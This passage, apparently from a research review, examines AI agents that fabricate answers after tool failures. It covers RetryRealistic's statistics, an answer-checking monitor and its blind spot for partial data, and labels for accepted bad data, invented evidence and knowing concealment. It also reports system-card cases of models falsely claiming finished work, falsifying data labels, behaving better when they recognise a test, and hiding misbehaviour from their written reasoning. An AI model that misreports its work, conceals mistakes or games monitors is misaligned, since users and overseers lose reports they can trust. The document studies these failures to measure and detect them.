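The groups faced different faults, so comparing them doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A call that returns half a table doesn't visibly fail, so all the runs with bad data fall in the first row, whatever the agent did. Without those runs, the fabrication rate in that row would be about 14 percent instead of 20.7, based on the published figures.

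The scoring also favours persistent agents, because a run that ends without an answer counts as an honest failure. Each agent had only 20 steps, so an agent that repeated a hopeless call until its steps ran out would count as honest without reporting anything.

It is fairer to compare runs with the same kind of fault. When the tool denied permission or required a login, agents fabricated in 11 to 15 percent of runs, regardless of how often they retried. When the fault was bad data, agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show an effect. Repeating the call could not have fixed the data anyway, because the fault also corrupted every later result. To find out whether retrying itself makes agents more honest, researchers would have to make a random half of the agents retry.

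### Checking answers against tool outputs

The researchers also built a monitor that checks the agent's final answer before the user sees it. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. For other answers, code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and flags the answer if none appear. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate its result. Finally, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If the monitor flags an answer, the agent can revise it once.

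An early version relied only on a language model's judgment of whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

With the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also watches the run after an error appears and advises the agent. The table compares the monitor with two other changes, using results pooled over the four agents. The honest-failure rates in the last two rows are calculated from the other columns.

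| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Monitor with only the code checks on answers | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |
| Instruction never to fabricate | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% | 52% |

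The monitor helped least with partial data. In the revenue example, the code would add up the same half of the table, get 32,000 and accept the answer. The advice didn't help much either, because it starts only after an error message. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted.

With the monitor, Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Sonnet is stronger than any of the four agents, so its advice may account for much of the improvement in recovery.

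Removing the agents' written reasoning left the rate of correct answers unchanged but raised fabrication by 8.3 points. Written reasoning therefore seems to have led agents to report failure honestly in some cases where they would otherwise have given a wrong answer, but it did not help them recover more often. Kraishan found that reasoning variants acknowledged faults less often than ordinary ones, but that experiment compared different models, while this one compared the same models with and without written reasoning.

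Telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication when they could see that something had failed. When they were denied permission, the fabrication rate fell from 15 to 6 percent. The instruction had no effect when they received partial data, because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table has no reason to think the instruction applies.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested a more specific instruction, a single added sentence that required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. This lowered the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10 to 0.87 percent, improving 92 of the 688 responses and making one worse. Developers could easily add the sentence, and the prompts of the nine agent frameworks that the researchers examined did not specify what to do when a tool fails. But every tool result in these 688 cases was unusable, so the test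 did not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The instruction might also do little for the revenue task, where the agent would probably write "OK".

### Grading the answer or the behaviour

RetryRealistic first had language models classify how each run went wrong, with categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on the category in only 67 percent of 216 runs (kappa 0.58). When the models instead compared the final answer with the known one and chose among the three outcomes, they agreed on 94 percent of the same runs (kappa 0.91).

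Checking an answer is easier than classifying behaviour, because the judge has the correct answer and only has to compare. To classify behaviour, the judge has to decide which part of a run caused the failure, and one run can contain a loop, a change of goal and a false claim. Agreement between two Claude models doesn't prove that either is right, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. Knowing that an answer is wrong also doesn't explain how the agent reached it.

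### Three explanations for a false report

A false report can come from accepting bad data, inventing evidence or knowingly concealing a mistake. Each label requires different evidence:

| Label | What the record has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted bad data | The tool returned wrong or incomplete data, and the answer follows from it | The agent adds up half a table and reports 32,000 as the full total |
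| Invented evidence | The agent claims a value, an action or a check that appears nowhere in the complete record | The agent reports that all tests pass but never ran them |
| Knowingly concealed a mistake | The agent identified the mistake before reporting, then denied it or left it out when the user needed to know | The agent writes in its reasoning that it deleted the wrong file, then reports that everything went well |

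RetryRealistic uses "fabrication" to cover the first two as well as simple arithmetic errors. It counts the revenue answer as fabrication, although the agent invented none of the numbers. Zhao and colleagues found fabrication in 26 percent of failed command-line runs, but that figure doesn't measure knowing concealment either.

A grader also needs evidence to tell whether an agent's excuse is false. In an example from *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, an agent receives an unreadable account balance and replies that it is not able to access balances. This excuse is false if the tool exists to look up balances but may be true otherwise, so the paper gives its grader the tool's description. The grader's labels matched human labels in 94.4 percent of the relevant cases in a small sample.

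Concealment is the hardest to establish because it depends on whether the agent had noticed its mistake. The agent's written reasoning can be direct evidence that it had, and so can an attempted repair that the final report leaves out. A wrong report alone is not direct evidence, and neither is an apology made after the user points out the mistake, because the agent may have learned of it only then.

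### Misreported work in developers' system cards

Developers now test for false reports before releasing a model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about its work, such as claims of actions or checks it had not carried out. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

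OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of both tests on two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's on the coding tasks and nearly 16 times on the missing search tool. The older Luna model's rate was more than 3 times the newer one's on the coding tasks and nearly 3 times on the missing search tool. These comparisons show improvement between generations, but they don't estimate how often the models mislead users in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose difficult cases and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour.

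A simulation based on 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI staff comes closer to ordinary use. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62 percent of Astra's runs and 19.46 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags often concern overstated confidence or success. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that became less common.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came closest to measuring concealment. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in any of 20,000 runs. After some of the falsifications, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction, but OpenAI doesn't report how often. These cases also began with a falsification, so they don't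 show how often a model hides an honest mistake.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this model as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task, though the summary gives no rate. The card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert low-harm claims that it knew to be false.

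An outside test of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 shows why graders should compare a report with the work itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its solutions made the grader look mistaken, but the code used slightly different numbers from those in the account, which changed what the solutions did. peralice calls this lying, although the mismatch does not show whether the model had registered it. peralice describes the findings as very tentative and judges that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

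Rates of misbehaviour in tests may also be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, and Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

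A model's written reasoning is the best evidence that it knowingly concealed something, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote there. When its reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the reasoning's form or content in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra misreports its work, the lack of an admission in its reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it would be for Sol.
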